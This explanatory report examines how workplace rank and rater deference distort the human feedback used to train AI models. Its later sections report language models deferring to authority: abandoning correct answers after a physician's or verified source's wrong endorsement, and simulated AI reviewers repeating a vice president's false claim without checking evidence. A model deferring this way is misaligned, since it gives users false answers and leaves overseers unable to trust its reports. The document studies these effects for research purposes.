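Label errors do less damage when they are random. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) took 160,800 comparisons from the same Anthropic dataset, swapped the winner and loser in a random share of them, and trained reward models on the altered data. Halving the average score gap between better and worse answers took swapping about 16% of the labels for a small model and about 33% for a larger one.

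The damage barely showed in the usual test of a reward model, which is how often it picks the answer that people preferred. With 10% of the labels swapped, the small model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Wu also used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 candidate answers. With half the labels swapped, a reward model trained on the original labels rated the picks no higher than random ones. The damaged model's own scores still rose as the number of candidates grew, so a company watching those scores would have thought the answers were improving.

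Wu also found that swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs where the two options were closest nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the 30% with the clearest winners left most of it intact. Deference may also be concentrated in close pairs, since an agent who barely prefers B loses little by choosing A.

Random swaps differ from deference because they go in both directions. Suppose 30% of the support department's labels are swapped at random. On average, 3.9 of the 13 labels for B become labels for A, and 2.1 of the seven for A become labels for B. B still leads by 11.2 to 8.8, and at β = 0.1 the model writes B about 92% of the time. The six agents who defer are also 30% of the department, but they all switch from B to A, and the model then writes A 99.8% of the time. Random swaps weaken a majority, but on average they reverse it only if they affect more than half of the labels.

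Wu also tested whether people notice when someone changes their choice. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and explained some of their choices. Four times per worker, the page asking for an explanation presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Workers did not point out 91% of the 200 swaps. In 21% of the swaps, their explanation described the content of the rejected answer. In about 35%, it still fit their original choice, so some workers may have remembered that choice without objecting.

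If a quality checker overruled a rater, the rater might not notice even if the software displayed the final label. This is an extrapolation from Wu's study, where workers had no boss or checker and the swap was hard to spot because they saw only one answer on the page.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) mathematically analyzes bias in one direction, where raters tend to favor answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief. If this tendency gives the agreeing answers a higher average score than the correct ones, training begins to make the model agree more often.

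To see how common such score gaps are, they collected factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correct replies to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring reply from a larger set of candidates increased agreement with the mistake on those questions and reduced it on the others.

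The same mathematics would apply to raters who favor answers that match the director's views, because it depends on the direction of the bias, not its cause. Shapira and colleagues didn't study workplaces, so their 30% to 40% figure doesn't measure how often labels favor a director's views.

### Estimating who is accurate

Developers who don't want to count everyone equally can estimate each rater's accuracy from the labels themselves. The standard method comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, who wanted to estimate errors in patient records when nobody knew the true answers. *DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of video clips with labels for states such as boredom and frustration, used it in four steps:

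1. Estimate the correct answer for each item from everyone's labels.
2. Compare each rater's labels with those answers to estimate how often the rater is wrong.
3. Estimate the correct answers again, taking these error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error rates are low enough or a set number of rounds has passed.

The full method works with probabilities instead of firm answers, and it can estimate a separate error rate for each true answer. For example, a cautious team lead might almost never approve a wrong reply but often reject a correct one. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2020) applies the method to anesthetists' ratings of patients' health and dentists' assessments of teeth.

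In the simplest version, for yes-or-no questions, a rater who is right with probability p gets the weight

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

This weight is 2.20 for someone who is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for someone who is right 60% of the time, so the first person counts about 5.4 times as much as the second. Someone who is right half the time has a weight of zero.

Weighting can help a lot when raters differ in skill. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated five expert and seven mediocre raters. With three labels per item, Dawid and Skene's method recovered the correct label 88.7% of the time, compared with 85.4% for a majority vote. Its lead grew to about nine percentage points in another simulation where raters' errors depended on the true answer, but neither simulation was about subordinates who copy a boss.

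The method works only for questions with correct answers, such as whether a reply states the refund policy accurately. If labelers were choosing between style A and style B, it would treat the more common preference as correct and label everyone else inaccurate.

It also assumes that raters make their errors independently, so that once the true answer to an item is known, one rater's label gives no further information about another's. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) calls this the key assumption.

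### How copying makes the director look accurate

Suppose the support department judges whether each of many replies states the refund policy correctly. The director is right 60% of the time, and six agents always copy the director. The other 13 people judge independently, and each is right 70% of the time. The company starts with a majority vote, breaks ties at random, and then follows the four steps in their simplest form.

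| | Director and six copiers | 13 independent raters |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 70% |
| Estimated accuracy after the first vote | 88% | 62% |
| Combined weight in the next vote | 13.6 | 6.6 |
| Estimated accuracy after that vote | 100% | 54% |

The seven people whose labels match win most of the first votes, so they look accurate. In the next vote, they together outweigh the other 13 people, even when all 13 disagree with them. The director's label then becomes the "correct" answer to every item, so the director appears never to make a mistake.

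In this case, the method for rewarding accuracy gives the least accurate person complete control, so the company ends up with labels that are right 60% of the time. The simple majority vote it started with was right 72% of the time, and a majority vote of the 13 independent raters would have been right 94%.

Using probabilities doesn't prevent this. If seven people's errors were independent, the most likely explanation for their constant agreement would be that none of them ever erred. Pullin and colleagues warn that the standard procedure often produces implausible accuracy estimates of exactly 0 or 1. Their software avoids this by starting from the assumption that raters are right about 60% of the time, given about as much weight as eight labels. This assumption would hardly affect the estimate for a director who had labeled hundreds of replies.

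The example is deliberately extreme. Agents who copied the director only occasionally would distort the estimates less, and a director who was right 95% of the time would deserve a high weight. But the method can't distinguish between people who match the director because they all know the policy and people who match because they are afraid to disagree.

### Methods for raters who aren't independent

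Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, replace the assumption that raters vote independently with a model of who tends to vote with whom. Each rater has a tendency to say yes that depends on the true answer, and each pair of raters has a number for how strongly their votes go together. The number is positive if the two tend to say yes together more often than their individual tendencies would predict, and negative if they do so less often.

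If these pair numbers are the same whether the true answer is yes or no, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but with weights that account for redundant agreement. In the refund example, an ideal method would count the director and the six copiers as one opinion, so the 13 independent raters would decide every item.

If the correlation between two people's labels depends on the true answer, their agreement is itself evidence about that answer. Suppose agents copy the director mainly when a reply is wrong, because disagreeing then would embarrass the director. Unanimous approval would be a reason for suspicion. A weighted vote can't account for this because it only adds up individual labels, so the best rule also includes terms for pairs of people who vote the same way.

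Ignoring dependence between raters can lead the standard rule to assign a probability close to 1 to the wrong answer. The researchers give an example with three raters in which this happens even though the rule uses the correct accuracy for each of them. They also prove that in some cases the standard rule keeps making mistakes no matter how many people vote, while a rule that models the dependence becomes nearly perfect.

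Another approach assumes that several raters share a hidden influence. In the support department, this could be a meeting where the director gave an opinion on certain replies. The agents' labels might be independent after accounting for which replies the director discussed, but look unusually similar to anyone who didn't know which ones those were.

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested their method on six AI judges that rated relevance, toxicity and summaries, and it did better than the standard methods. AI judges tend to make the same mistakes because they share training data and designs, so the results are only indirect evidence about employees who share a boss. A company would also need many items labeled by the same people to estimate the number for each pair of people, and a department of 20 has 190 pairs.

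The pair numbers are also symmetric, so the company can tell from them that the director and an agent vote together, but not which one follows the other. It would still have to find out whose opinion it was counting.

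## Whether senior judgment makes a better model

A company that can't tell whose opinion its labels record could avoid the problem by asking only one person. In *AI Evals*, a guide to testing AI products, Husain and Shankar advise most small and medium-sized companies to appoint one expert in the subject as a "benevolent dictator" with the final say on quality. This could be a psychologist for a mental health chatbot or a lawyer for a tool that analyzes legal documents.

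### The case for a single judge

A single judge gives the model one standard to learn, because no colleague's labels contradict the judge's. The process is also fast, since it requires no meetings to settle disagreements. Husain and Shankar suggest that the expert spend half an hour reading 20 to 50 outputs after every significant change to a product. If a label turns out to be wrong, the company also knows who is accountable and can ask that person about it.

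Husain and Shankar advise choosing the dictator for expertise rather than rank. They would accept a product manager who understands the users, and they expect the dictator to listen to other people. A company that gives the job to its most senior available employee on the basis of seniority alone isn't following their advice.

Husain and Shankar make an exception for large organizations and for those that work in several fields or cultures, which may need several raters. These raters follow a procedure like the one Databricks recommends, but if they still disagree after clarifying the written criteria, an expert decides and records the reason. Husain and Shankar think one expert is often enough even in a larger company. If a product seems to need five experts to judge a single conversation, they suspect that its scope is too broad.

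The guide draws on its authors' experience of teaching more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, not on experiments, and they call their recommendations "sharp opinions about what works in most cases". They also say that a single judge can be inconsistent, because people's idea of a good answer changes as they read more answers. An expert might approve of a chatbot that passes every refund request to a human, then read several conversations and realize how much this frustrates customers. Unless the expert revises the early labels, the model learns from labels that follow two different standards.

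### The lawyers' dispute over who should train the classifier

Lawyers argued about the same question in 2013. In US lawsuits, each side has to hand over relevant documents, often from collections too large to read in full. Lawyers therefore label some documents and train a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, on them to find the rest. They disagreed about whether the labelers had to be experts in the subject of the case or could be cheaper contract lawyers.

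Losey, in *Less Is More*, argued for as few trainers as possible, and ideally one expert. He had searched the emails of Enron, a bankrupt energy company, for evidence about employees who lost their jobs involuntarily, and had repeated the search nine months later. Of the 3,274 documents he read both times, he labeled only 63 differently. Most of the documents were obviously irrelevant, so he also used a stricter measure:

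overlap = documents marked relevant both times / documents marked relevant at least once

His overlap was 77%. In earlier studies by other researchers, it was 45% between two retired intelligence officers, 30% among three, and 16% among contract reviewers.

This comparison favors the single judge, because Losey's figure measures how often he agreed with himself, while the other studies measured agreement between different people. Someone who misunderstands the case can still be consistent, and Losey accepts that a trainer without real expertise may send a "consistently wrong message". His figure also comes from only one person and a topic he considers relatively simple.

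Losey's better argument is that a judge decides which documents are relevant. The trainer has to anticipate that expert's ruling, and he thinks a crowd of people who don't know the law can't help. He says an immigration case might depend on a document that he would dismiss as irrelevant because he doesn't know immigration law. He concedes that several ordinary reviewers might do just as well in a divorce case, where anyone can recognize an incriminating message.

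John Tredennick, head of the search-software company Catalyst, questioned the need for expert trainers. He recalls a panelist who was confident that four or five experts would be unworkable but wondered whether two or three might be acceptable. Catalyst's preliminary results suggested that its software could learn even from deliberately wrong labels and still do better than manual review, but Losey was skeptical.

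The information scientist William Webber offered Losey an explanation. A classifier of this kind learns which words tend to appear in relevant documents, so wrongly marking a document as relevant does little harm if it contains much the same vocabulary as the relevant ones. Webber expected serious harm if trainers didn't know the specialized terms that identify relevant documents, had a systematically wrong idea of relevance, or rejected too many relevant documents. A team that defers to a boss who is mistaken about relevance would have the second of these problems.

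Webber and Pickens (2013), in *Assessor Disagreement and Text Classifier Accuracy*, estimated that when someone other than the designated authority labels the training examples, lawyers have to read 25% further down the classifier's ranking, on average, to find the same number of relevant documents. Webber pointed out that using other trainers could still be cheaper overall.

Suppose training takes 2,000 labels, which cost $10 each from an expert and $1 each from a contract lawyer. Using the contract lawyer saves $18,000 on labels, but the resulting ranking requires reading 25% more documents, at $1 each. If the expert's ranking would require reading 40,000 documents, the extra reading costs $10,000, and the company still saves $8,000. If the expert's ranking would require reading 100,000, the extra reading costs $25,000, and the expert is cheaper.

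Since then, lawyers have found ways to use both. *The 2019 EDRM TAR Guidelines* (Baksa, 2019) reports that new professional guidelines kept the expert's role but recognized that newer software could reduce the expert's work. This software keeps learning from reviewers' decisions throughout a project, which makes it harder to leave all the training to one person. Kilpatrick Townsend's *TAR 2.0… Show Me What Ya Got* describes an April 2025 ruling by a federal court in New Jersey in a lawsuit over insulin prices. The court allowed Express Scripts to train the software on all reviewers' decisions for most of the project. Near the end, the company could switch to using only decisions that had passed a quality check, if it told the plaintiffs in advance. WilmerHale's *10 Things New Lawyers Should Know About Technology-Assisted Review* (2026) still advises lawyers to settle at the start who the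 experts will be and how they define relevance.

### Giving experienced programmers more weight

An experiment on code review tested whether giving experienced people's feedback more weight improves a model. In code review, developers read a colleague's proposed change to a program and comment on any problems. Lin, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation*, fine-tuned a model called CodeReviewer to write such comments, using 141,259 human comments from open-source projects. Ordinary training gives every comment equal weight. Lin and colleagues multiplied the penalty for failing to predict a comment by

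weight = exp(1 + reviewer's share of past work)

The share is the fraction of earlier changes the reviewer wrote, the fraction of earlier reviews they took part in, or a combination of the two. A newcomer with a share of zero gets a weight of 2.72, and someone who did half the past work gets 4.48, or about 1.65 times as much. Even someone who did all of it would get only 2.72 times the newcomer's weight.

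The researchers trained 12 versions of the model, varying how they combined the two kinds of experience and whether they measured experience across the whole project, a large part of it, or a single folder. Two former software engineers on the team then evaluated 100 comments from each model without knowing which model had produced them.

| Comments out of 100 | Equal weights | Range across the 12 weighted versions |
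|---|---|---|
| Applicable to the code | 42 | 37 to 54 |
| Suggest a solution | 27 | 24 to 42 |
| Identify a functional problem | 7 | 8 to 16 |
| Ask a confused question | 7 | 2 to 6 |
| Make the same point as the human reviewer | 20 | 17 to 23 |

Lin and colleagues report gains of up to 29% in applicable comments (from 42 to 54) and 129% in functional problems found (from 7 to 16). These gains come from different versions of the model. The version with 54 applicable comments found 12 functional problems, and the one that found 16 wrote 46 applicable comments. On each measure, only the best version's gain was statistically significant, and the best of 12 results is probably due partly to luck. But all 12 versions found more functional problems than the original model, and 11 wrote more applicable comments.

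The weighted models may have learned experienced reviewers' habits. Lin and colleagues compared comments from the most and least experienced reviewers. The most experienced gave reasons for their comments 34 percentage points more often and raised more functional problems, while the least experienced more often discussed names and layout.

The weights don't measure seniority in the usual sense. When the share is measured by folder, a junior developer who maintains a folder gets a lot of extra weight there, while a chief engineer who has never worked on it gets none. Familiarity with particular code may not be the most important kind of experience. Lin and colleagues cite a study of the OpenDev project in which reviewers' coding experience did most to make their comments useful, while past work on the specific file made no significant difference.

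How the training favors experienced reviewers also matters. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers repeated training comments from reviewers who had done at least 5% of the past work. When they retested this method alongside the new one, it produced between 38 and 44 applicable comments, about as many as equal weighting did.

*Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments* (2026) criticizes the assumptions that every human comment is worth imitating and that a small piece of code contains enough information to explain it. An experienced reviewer may object to a change because it conflicts with something elsewhere in the program. A model that sees only the changed lines can learn to repeat the objection but not when to make it, no matter how much weight the reviewer's comments get in training.

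### Eleven consultants and eleven models

The choice of expert matters more when experts disagree. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) studied labels from 11 intensive-care consultants (senior doctors) at a Glasgow hospital. Each consultant had graded the same 60 cases from A (relatively stable) to E (severely unstable), using two drug doses and four measurements such as heart rate. The researchers trained a separate classifier on each consultant's labels.

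They then tested the classifiers on 2,600 cases from another intensive-care dataset. Within the next hour, half of these patients left intensive care alive and the other half died. The classifiers' grades had an average pairwise kappa of only 0.255, so a hospital's model could differ greatly depending on which consultant it appointed as its single judge.

The researchers also compared two ways of combining the consultants' labels. A classifier trained on the majority vote of all 11 scored 0.254 on F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. They counted a consultant as "learnable" if a classifier trained on that consultant's labels could reproduce them with a score above 0.7. A classifier trained on a vote among only the learnable consultants scored 0.438 and beat almost all the individual consultants' classifiers.

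A consultant's grades can be learnable without being right. If a consultant graded every patient C, a model could learn to predict the grades perfectly, but they would be medically useless. Two of the most learnable consultants also graded very differently. One gave a C to 3% of the cases and the other to 37%, and their classifiers agreed with a kappa of only 0.27.

The test also favored consultants who used extreme grades. It counted a classifier as right only if it gave an A to a patient about to leave or an E to one about to die, so a consultant who preferred the middle grades produced a classifier that scored badly. Even the score of 0.438 is low, and Sylolypavan and colleagues acknowledge that most of their classifiers performed poorly, perhaps because they had so few training cases.

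They also looked for a "super expert" whose labels should settle disagreements. The data were anonymous, so they didn't know which consultants were more senior, and instead checked whether the classifiers that best reproduced their own consultant's labels also did best on the outside cases. The correlation was 0.51. When they used several hours of data for each patient, it was 0.64 or −0.51, depending on how they converted the grades into predictions. They concluded that a super expert may not always exist.

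This is weak evidence about seniority, because it measures how well a classifier can imitate someone, not how experienced that person is. The study also can't show whether consultants train better models than junior doctors, because all 11 doctors were consultants. Sylolypavan and colleagues suggest that future studies record each rater's experience and use it to weight that rater's labels.

### Senior and junior lawyers on the same emails

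Vinjumur (2015), in *Evaluating Expertise and Sample Bias Effects for Privilege Classification in E-Discovery*, directly compared senior and junior labels. The task was to identify privileged emails, which a company may withhold from the other side because, for example, they contain confidential legal advice. For a research competition in 2010, junior lawyers had labeled 6,766 Enron emails with their attachments, following guidelines from a senior litigator. The senior litigator then reviewed 536 of them, including 237 whose labels competing teams had appealed, 76 that had received conflicting labels, and a random sample of 223.

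Vinjumur trained classifiers on three sets of 279 emails:

- disputed emails with the senior litigator's labels
- the same disputed emails with the junior lawyers' labels
- other emails with the junior lawyers' labels, from the much larger group that the senior litigator hadn't reviewed

For each set, one classifier used information about who wrote to whom, another used the words in the emails, and a third used both. Vinjumur tested them on 252 emails chosen to represent the collection and treated the senior litigator's labels as correct.

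On the disputed emails, senior and junior labels produced comparable results for the first two types of classifier. For the third type, which used both kinds of information, senior labels led to significantly higher recall, the share of privileged emails that a classifier finds. Classifiers trained on the ordinary emails with junior labels did best overall, and for all three types their recall was significantly higher than when trained on the disputed emails with junior labels. Vinjumur plots 95% confidence intervals without listing their values, and describes them as fairly wide.

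The results are surprising because the senior and junior labels were so different. Vinjumur's dissertation, *Predictive Coding Techniques with Manual Review to Identify Privileged Documents in E-Discovery* (2018), reports that the senior litigator changed 39% of the 313 appealed or conflicting labels, 60 to "privileged" and 63 to "not privileged". Disputed emails may be poor training material, whoever labels them. They are often the hardest cases, and the teams had reason to appeal only labels that hurt their own scores.

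Companies often send only disputed items to their most senior person, then train on that person's labels. Vinjumur's findings suggest that a representative selection of items can matter more than the rater's seniority. But Vinjumur didn't train a classifier on senior labels for ordinary emails, and such a classifier might have done better still.

### When the senior person's labels are also the test

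Vinjumur's test gave the senior litigator's labels an advantage, because the same person supplied the correct answers. In the random sample, the senior litigator changed 51 of the 223 junior labels (23%), and all 51 counted as junior errors. In the dissertation, Vinjumur acknowledges that the senior litigator may also have made mistakes but ignores them, believing their effect is small.

Mistakes in gold labels can make an accurate rater fail a test and can also make the better of two classifiers look worse. Suppose a senior lawyer labels 100 test emails and gets 10 wrong. A classifier trained on the senior lawyer's labels reproduces all 100 labels, including the mistakes. Another classifier, trained on junior lawyers' labels, is right about those 10 emails but wrong about five others. Measured against the senior lawyer's labels, the first classifier scores 100% and the second 85%, even though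 the first is right about 90 emails and the second about 95.

| | Classifier trained by the senior lawyer | Classifier trained by the junior lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | 90% | 95% |
| Score against the senior lawyer's labels | 100% | 85% |

The better classifier scores 15 points lower than the worse one. Adding more test emails wouldn't fix this if the senior lawyer made the same kinds of mistakes on them.

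One way to check for this problem is to swap the roles. *Impact of Surrogate Assessments on High-Recall Retrieval* (Roegiest, Cormack and colleagues, 2015) reanalyzes data from earlier studies in which one person had the authority to define relevance and others could stand in as trainers. Replacing the authority with a single stand-in often made the classifier much worse, as judged by the authority's labels. The same happened when the researchers treated the stand-in's labels as correct and trained the classifier on the authority's. The researchers conclude that the authority may not have had any special skill and that the two people may simply have had different ideas of relevance.

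Several stand-ins together could match and sometimes outperform the authority, even when tested against the authority's own labels. It also helped if stand-ins marked borderline documents as relevant. A company that can't afford much of an expert's time may do better with several less expert raters than with one.

Testing against junior labels creates the opposite problem. In a discussion on Losey's blog, Jeremy Pickens, Catalyst's chief scientist, questioned Losey's hope that data from a document review at Oracle would show the value of expert trainers. Contract lawyers had apparently supplied some of the answers in that review, and Pickens asked how their labels, if unreliable, could show that experts are better.

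Experts don't always stand by their own labels either. In the same discussion, the computer scientist Gordon Cormack described checking 100 labels by Maura Grossman, who had been the authority in a 2009 competition. He disagreed with 10. When Grossman looked at those 10 again, she kept five, called two arguable and reversed three. Cormack warned that these were unusually controversial documents, so the reversals don't give her general error rate. Grossman and Cormack argue that the quality of a document review is "not simply a matter of opinion" and that researchers can show objectively that some reviews are better than others.

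Testing a model against the senior person's labels makes sense when that person's decision defines the right answer, as in Coyne's extension role. Vinjumur defends the choice on these grounds, because one senior attorney certifies that a document review is correct and complete. But the other side can challenge that certification and have a court decide, so the attorney's view can be authoritative within the firm and still be legally wrong. The intensive-care study avoids this problem because patients' outcomes don't depend on which consultant trained the classifier.

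### Credentials and paid experts

A company without a suitable expert can hire one, but it usually has to choose by credentials. AnkiHub hired fourth-year medical students to evaluate how its AI system handled medical content. Husain and Shankar approve of this because the students served as the company's subject experts. The 2026 ReportLogic project required a higher qualification of its adjudicator, a doctorate in the field.

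Credentials don't guarantee that experts will agree. Sylolypavan and colleagues cite studies in which agreement (kappa) was 0.34 among pathologists diagnosing breast lesions, 0.28 among specialist psychiatrists diagnosing major depression, and 0.085 among clinical raters identifying pneumonia from chest X-ray reports. The X-ray study concluded that medical training alone was not enough for high agreement.

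Greater expertise within a profession may not change the labels much either. In *Variations in Assessor Agreement in Due Diligence*, nine lawyers with different levels of expertise marked the passages relevant to five topics in 50 contracts. They mostly agreed on where the relevant material was, but agreed less on how much surrounding text to include. The researchers found no strong differences between levels of expertise. They then trained models on each lawyer's labels, and the models agreed with one another about as much as the lawyers had. A model trained on one lawyer's labels would probably learn that lawyer's habit of marking long or short passages.

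A senior reviewer's experience can also be in the wrong subject. Losey had decades of experience in document review, but in a 2015 experiment with hackers' forum messages, he had to act as the expert on CAPTCHA, the tests that websites use to block bots. According to the *TAR Course* on his blog, e-Discovery Team, he learned the subject as he went and found that he could do little to guide the project.

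Hiring outside specialists partly separates expertise from rank, because they don't control the pay of the employees who label the same items. But a specialist may want more work from the company. If the manager who hires specialists also judges their labels, they have the same incentive to agree with the manager that employees have in Prendergast's model.

### Choosing the judge for each task

Whether a senior person should have more influence depends on what makes a label right.

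| Task | What makes a label right | Whose judgment should count most |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a fault in a program | How the program behaves | Experienced programmers, whatever their title |
| Predicting whether a patient will survive | What happens to the patient | Doctors whose past predictions were accurate |
| Deciding whether an email is privileged | The law, as a court would apply it | Lawyers who know that area of law |
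| Judging whether an explanation is clear | Whether its readers understand it | Those readers |
| Choosing a formal or friendly tone | The company's preference | Whoever is responsible for its style |
| Deciding whether to offer a discount | The company's decision | Whoever has authority over prices |

The case for expertise is strongest in the first three tasks, because experts know things other people don't and the company can often check whether they were right. Lin and colleagues' results support giving moderately more weight on such tasks to people with relevant experience, regardless of job title. Several less expert raters may also do as well, as they did in Roegiest and colleagues' study.

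Readers are the best judges of clarity, and expertise can be a disadvantage. A tax partner may find an explanation clear because they already know what it is supposed to mean.

Tone and pricing are like the bank's house style, so one person with authority over them can serve the company well as both the judge and the source of the test labels.

Many labels combine several of these tasks. A pricing director could reject a draft because of an unauthorized discount, a factual mistake or a dislike of exclamation marks. The director has special authority only over the discount. If the company records just a thumbs down, the model can't learn which of the three caused the rejection, and the director's dislike of exclamation marks gets the same weight as the pricing policy.

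## How a trained model treats rank, and how it shapes the next round of feedback

A model trained on a hierarchy's feedback may learn what senior people prefer, or it may learn to defer to anyone who appears senior. Suppose the bank's assistant correctly tells a clerk that customers have 90 days to dispute a charge. The assistant is deferring to rank if it changes its answer to 60 days when the clerk says the head of disputes believes the limit is 60, but stays at 90 when the clerk attributes the same belief to a trainee.

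A model can learn senior people's preferences without deferring to them, or the reverse. For example, it can learn a director's preferences from thousands of labels that never mention a director, and then treat the director's messages like anyone else's. It can also defer to professors even if no professor rated its answers.

### Wrong answers from professors and physicians

*Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested 11 openly available models on multiple-choice questions in math, law and medicine. Each question appeared once on its own and eight times with a one-line note saying that someone thought a particular answer was right. That person had one of four levels of expertise, and at each level one note backed the correct answer and one backed a wrong answer.

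A small version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54.3% of one set of medical questions correctly without a note. The notes changed its accuracy by these amounts:

| Person named in the note | Note backs the correct answer | Note backs a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 points | −1.9 points |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 points | −3.3 points |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 points | −9.3 points |
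| Board-certified physician | +38.1 points | −35.6 points |

The physician's wrong answers also made the model more confident. Trusting a physician more than a student is reasonable when the model has no good answer, and it helped whenever the physician was right, but it does harm when the model drops a correct answer because of a title.

Other models were less consistent. On the math questions, one model's accuracy rose by 11 to 19 points after wrong endorsements, so the extra line probably affected some models in ways unrelated to expertise. Mammen and colleagues also report that models built for step-by-step reasoning were just as susceptible. But they read each model's probabilities for the answer letters directly, so those models couldn't use their main advantage, which is writing out their reasoning before they answer.

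Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) compared human experts with friends and with other language models in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*. They gave four models 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three datasets, and added a line such as "I asked 9 domain experts" with the experts' unanimous answer. They randomized whether that answer was right, so experts were no more reliable than friends or other models.

| Type of question | Followed nine wrong experts | Followed nine wrong language models |
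|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgment | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Some of these answers would have been wrong anyway, so the difference between the columns is more informative than either column alone. Friends had about as much influence as other language models.

In another test, one person and one language model gave opposite answers. When the person was an expert, 81% to 95% of the answers that changed moved toward the person, depending on the dataset. When the person was a friend, only 28% to 40% did. Even with an expert, the tested models changed only 7% to 13% of their answers.

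Giordano De Marzo of the University of Konstanz and two colleagues adapted Asch's line-judging experiments for AI models. Dolan (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* that the models answered every question correctly on their own but began to err when told in the prompt that a group had chosen the wrong line. They conformed more to groups labeled "scientists" or "judges" than to those labeled "kids" or "chatbots". Dolan gives no effect sizes for these labels.

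The effect isn't universal. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports a similar test in which two Llama models and gpt-oss-120B almost never followed a unanimous wrong majority. When the prompt named the famous experiment, gpt-oss-120B began to conform, but the Llama models still didn't. Some apparent conformity may therefore be a model reproducing a well-known result.

### Steering a model away from deference

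Mammen and colleagues tried to reduce the bias by changing the models' internal activations. For about 30 questions in each field, they wrote correct answers in the style of each level of expertise, without naming anyone's position. They then took the difference between a model's average activations over the professor-style answers and over the high-schooler-style answers. When they subtracted this difference while the model was answering, its accuracy after a physician's wrong endorsement recovered toward its original level. Adding it made people of low status more persuasive.

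The fix may not be dependable. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026), a follow-up on three models, found that high-status endorsements erased the correct answer from a late stage of the models' processing. An attempt to correct this with an averaged vector failed, and step-by-step reasoning only partly restored the answer.

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, had more success with a different kind of authority. They told eight models that a "verified source" supported wrong answers to trivia questions. Seven of the eight abandoned between 45% and 88% of the answers they had got right, while Gemini-3.1-Pro was unaffected. Removing an internal pattern associated with authority reduced this effect in four of the five open model families tested, with no detectable loss of general ability.

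They also found that deferring to a source and agreeing with a user are partly separate inside a model. In Qwen3.5, removing the pattern for sources reduced agreement with wrong sources by 70 percentage points, but removing the pattern for users reduced it by only 11. An assistant that a company has trained not to flatter users could therefore still accept any claim in a document marked as verified.

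### A vice president and an intern make the same claim

The professors and physicians in these prompts have expertise but no power over anyone. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a boss's authority. They simulated a company with AI models as the employees. One model had to write the official explanation of a technical incident, and another told it, wrongly, that an outside vendor was to blame. The researchers changed only the identity of the model making the false claim, and ran each version 120 times across ten models.

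| Who blamed the vendor | Reviewer repeated the false claim | Reviewer opened no evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Vice president who controls the reviewer's staffing and evaluation | 24 of 120 | 26 of 120 |
| Senior legal counsel | 8 of 120 | 9 of 120 |
| Engineering intern | 2 of 120 | 3 of 120 |
| Unlabeled colleague | 5 of 120 | 4 of 120 |

Reviewers that looked at the evidence almost never blamed the vendor. Reviewers published a conclusion that contradicted their private assessment in only 3 of 480 runs. The vice president's claim mainly reduced checking, so these models are more like the clerk who assumes the head must know the deadline than the one who fears a bad review. The runs with the vice president finished fastest and missed the fewest deadlines, so a company that measured only speed would have rated them best.

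A vice president has both a title and power, so Ma and colleagues varied these separately in another 48 runs. Power over the reviewer raised the error rate by 25 percentage points, while the title lowered it by 8. With so few runs, even the effect of power was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The researchers had also chosen two of the three models because they were sensitive to authority in the main test.

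Grok 4.20 Reasoning repeated the vice president's false claim in two-thirds of its runs, while GPT-5.6 Terra and three other models never did.

A title can matter when nobody has explicit power. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) describes pairs of identical copies of GPT-4.1-nano, a small, older model. When the prompt called one copy a "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee", their rates of deferring to each other differed by 35 percentage points. The gap disappeared when a weaker model had the senior title and a stronger one had the junior title.

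### Does the deference come from feedback?

None of these studies traces the effect to workplace feedback data. Bajaj and Tiganj suggest that training on human preferences may reward deference, but they didn't test this.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, looked for the stage of training at which deference appears. They tested 13 versions of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from base models, which have learned only from large amounts of text, to finished assistants. They measured how firmly a model held its answer separately from how far a suggestion moved it:

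lead = ln(probability of the model's own answer / probability of the suggested answer)

push = lead before the suggestion − lead after it

Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the suggested answer 10%. Its own answer leads by ln(8), or 2.08, in log-odds, so a suggestion that shifts the log-odds by 2.3 makes it switch. If a finished assistant gives the same two answers 97% and 1%, the lead is 4.57, and the same shift doesn't change its answer. Counting only switches would make the assistant look less deferential, although the suggestion moved both models equally.

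Every base model gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source, and the finished assistants ranked sources in the same order. Models therefore seem to learn which sources to trust from ordinary text, before anyone rates their answers. But base models mostly kept their answers when a user simply objected in conversation, while every version with further training changed its answers more often. That training includes imitating written examples as well as learning from preferences, so ratings may not be the cause.

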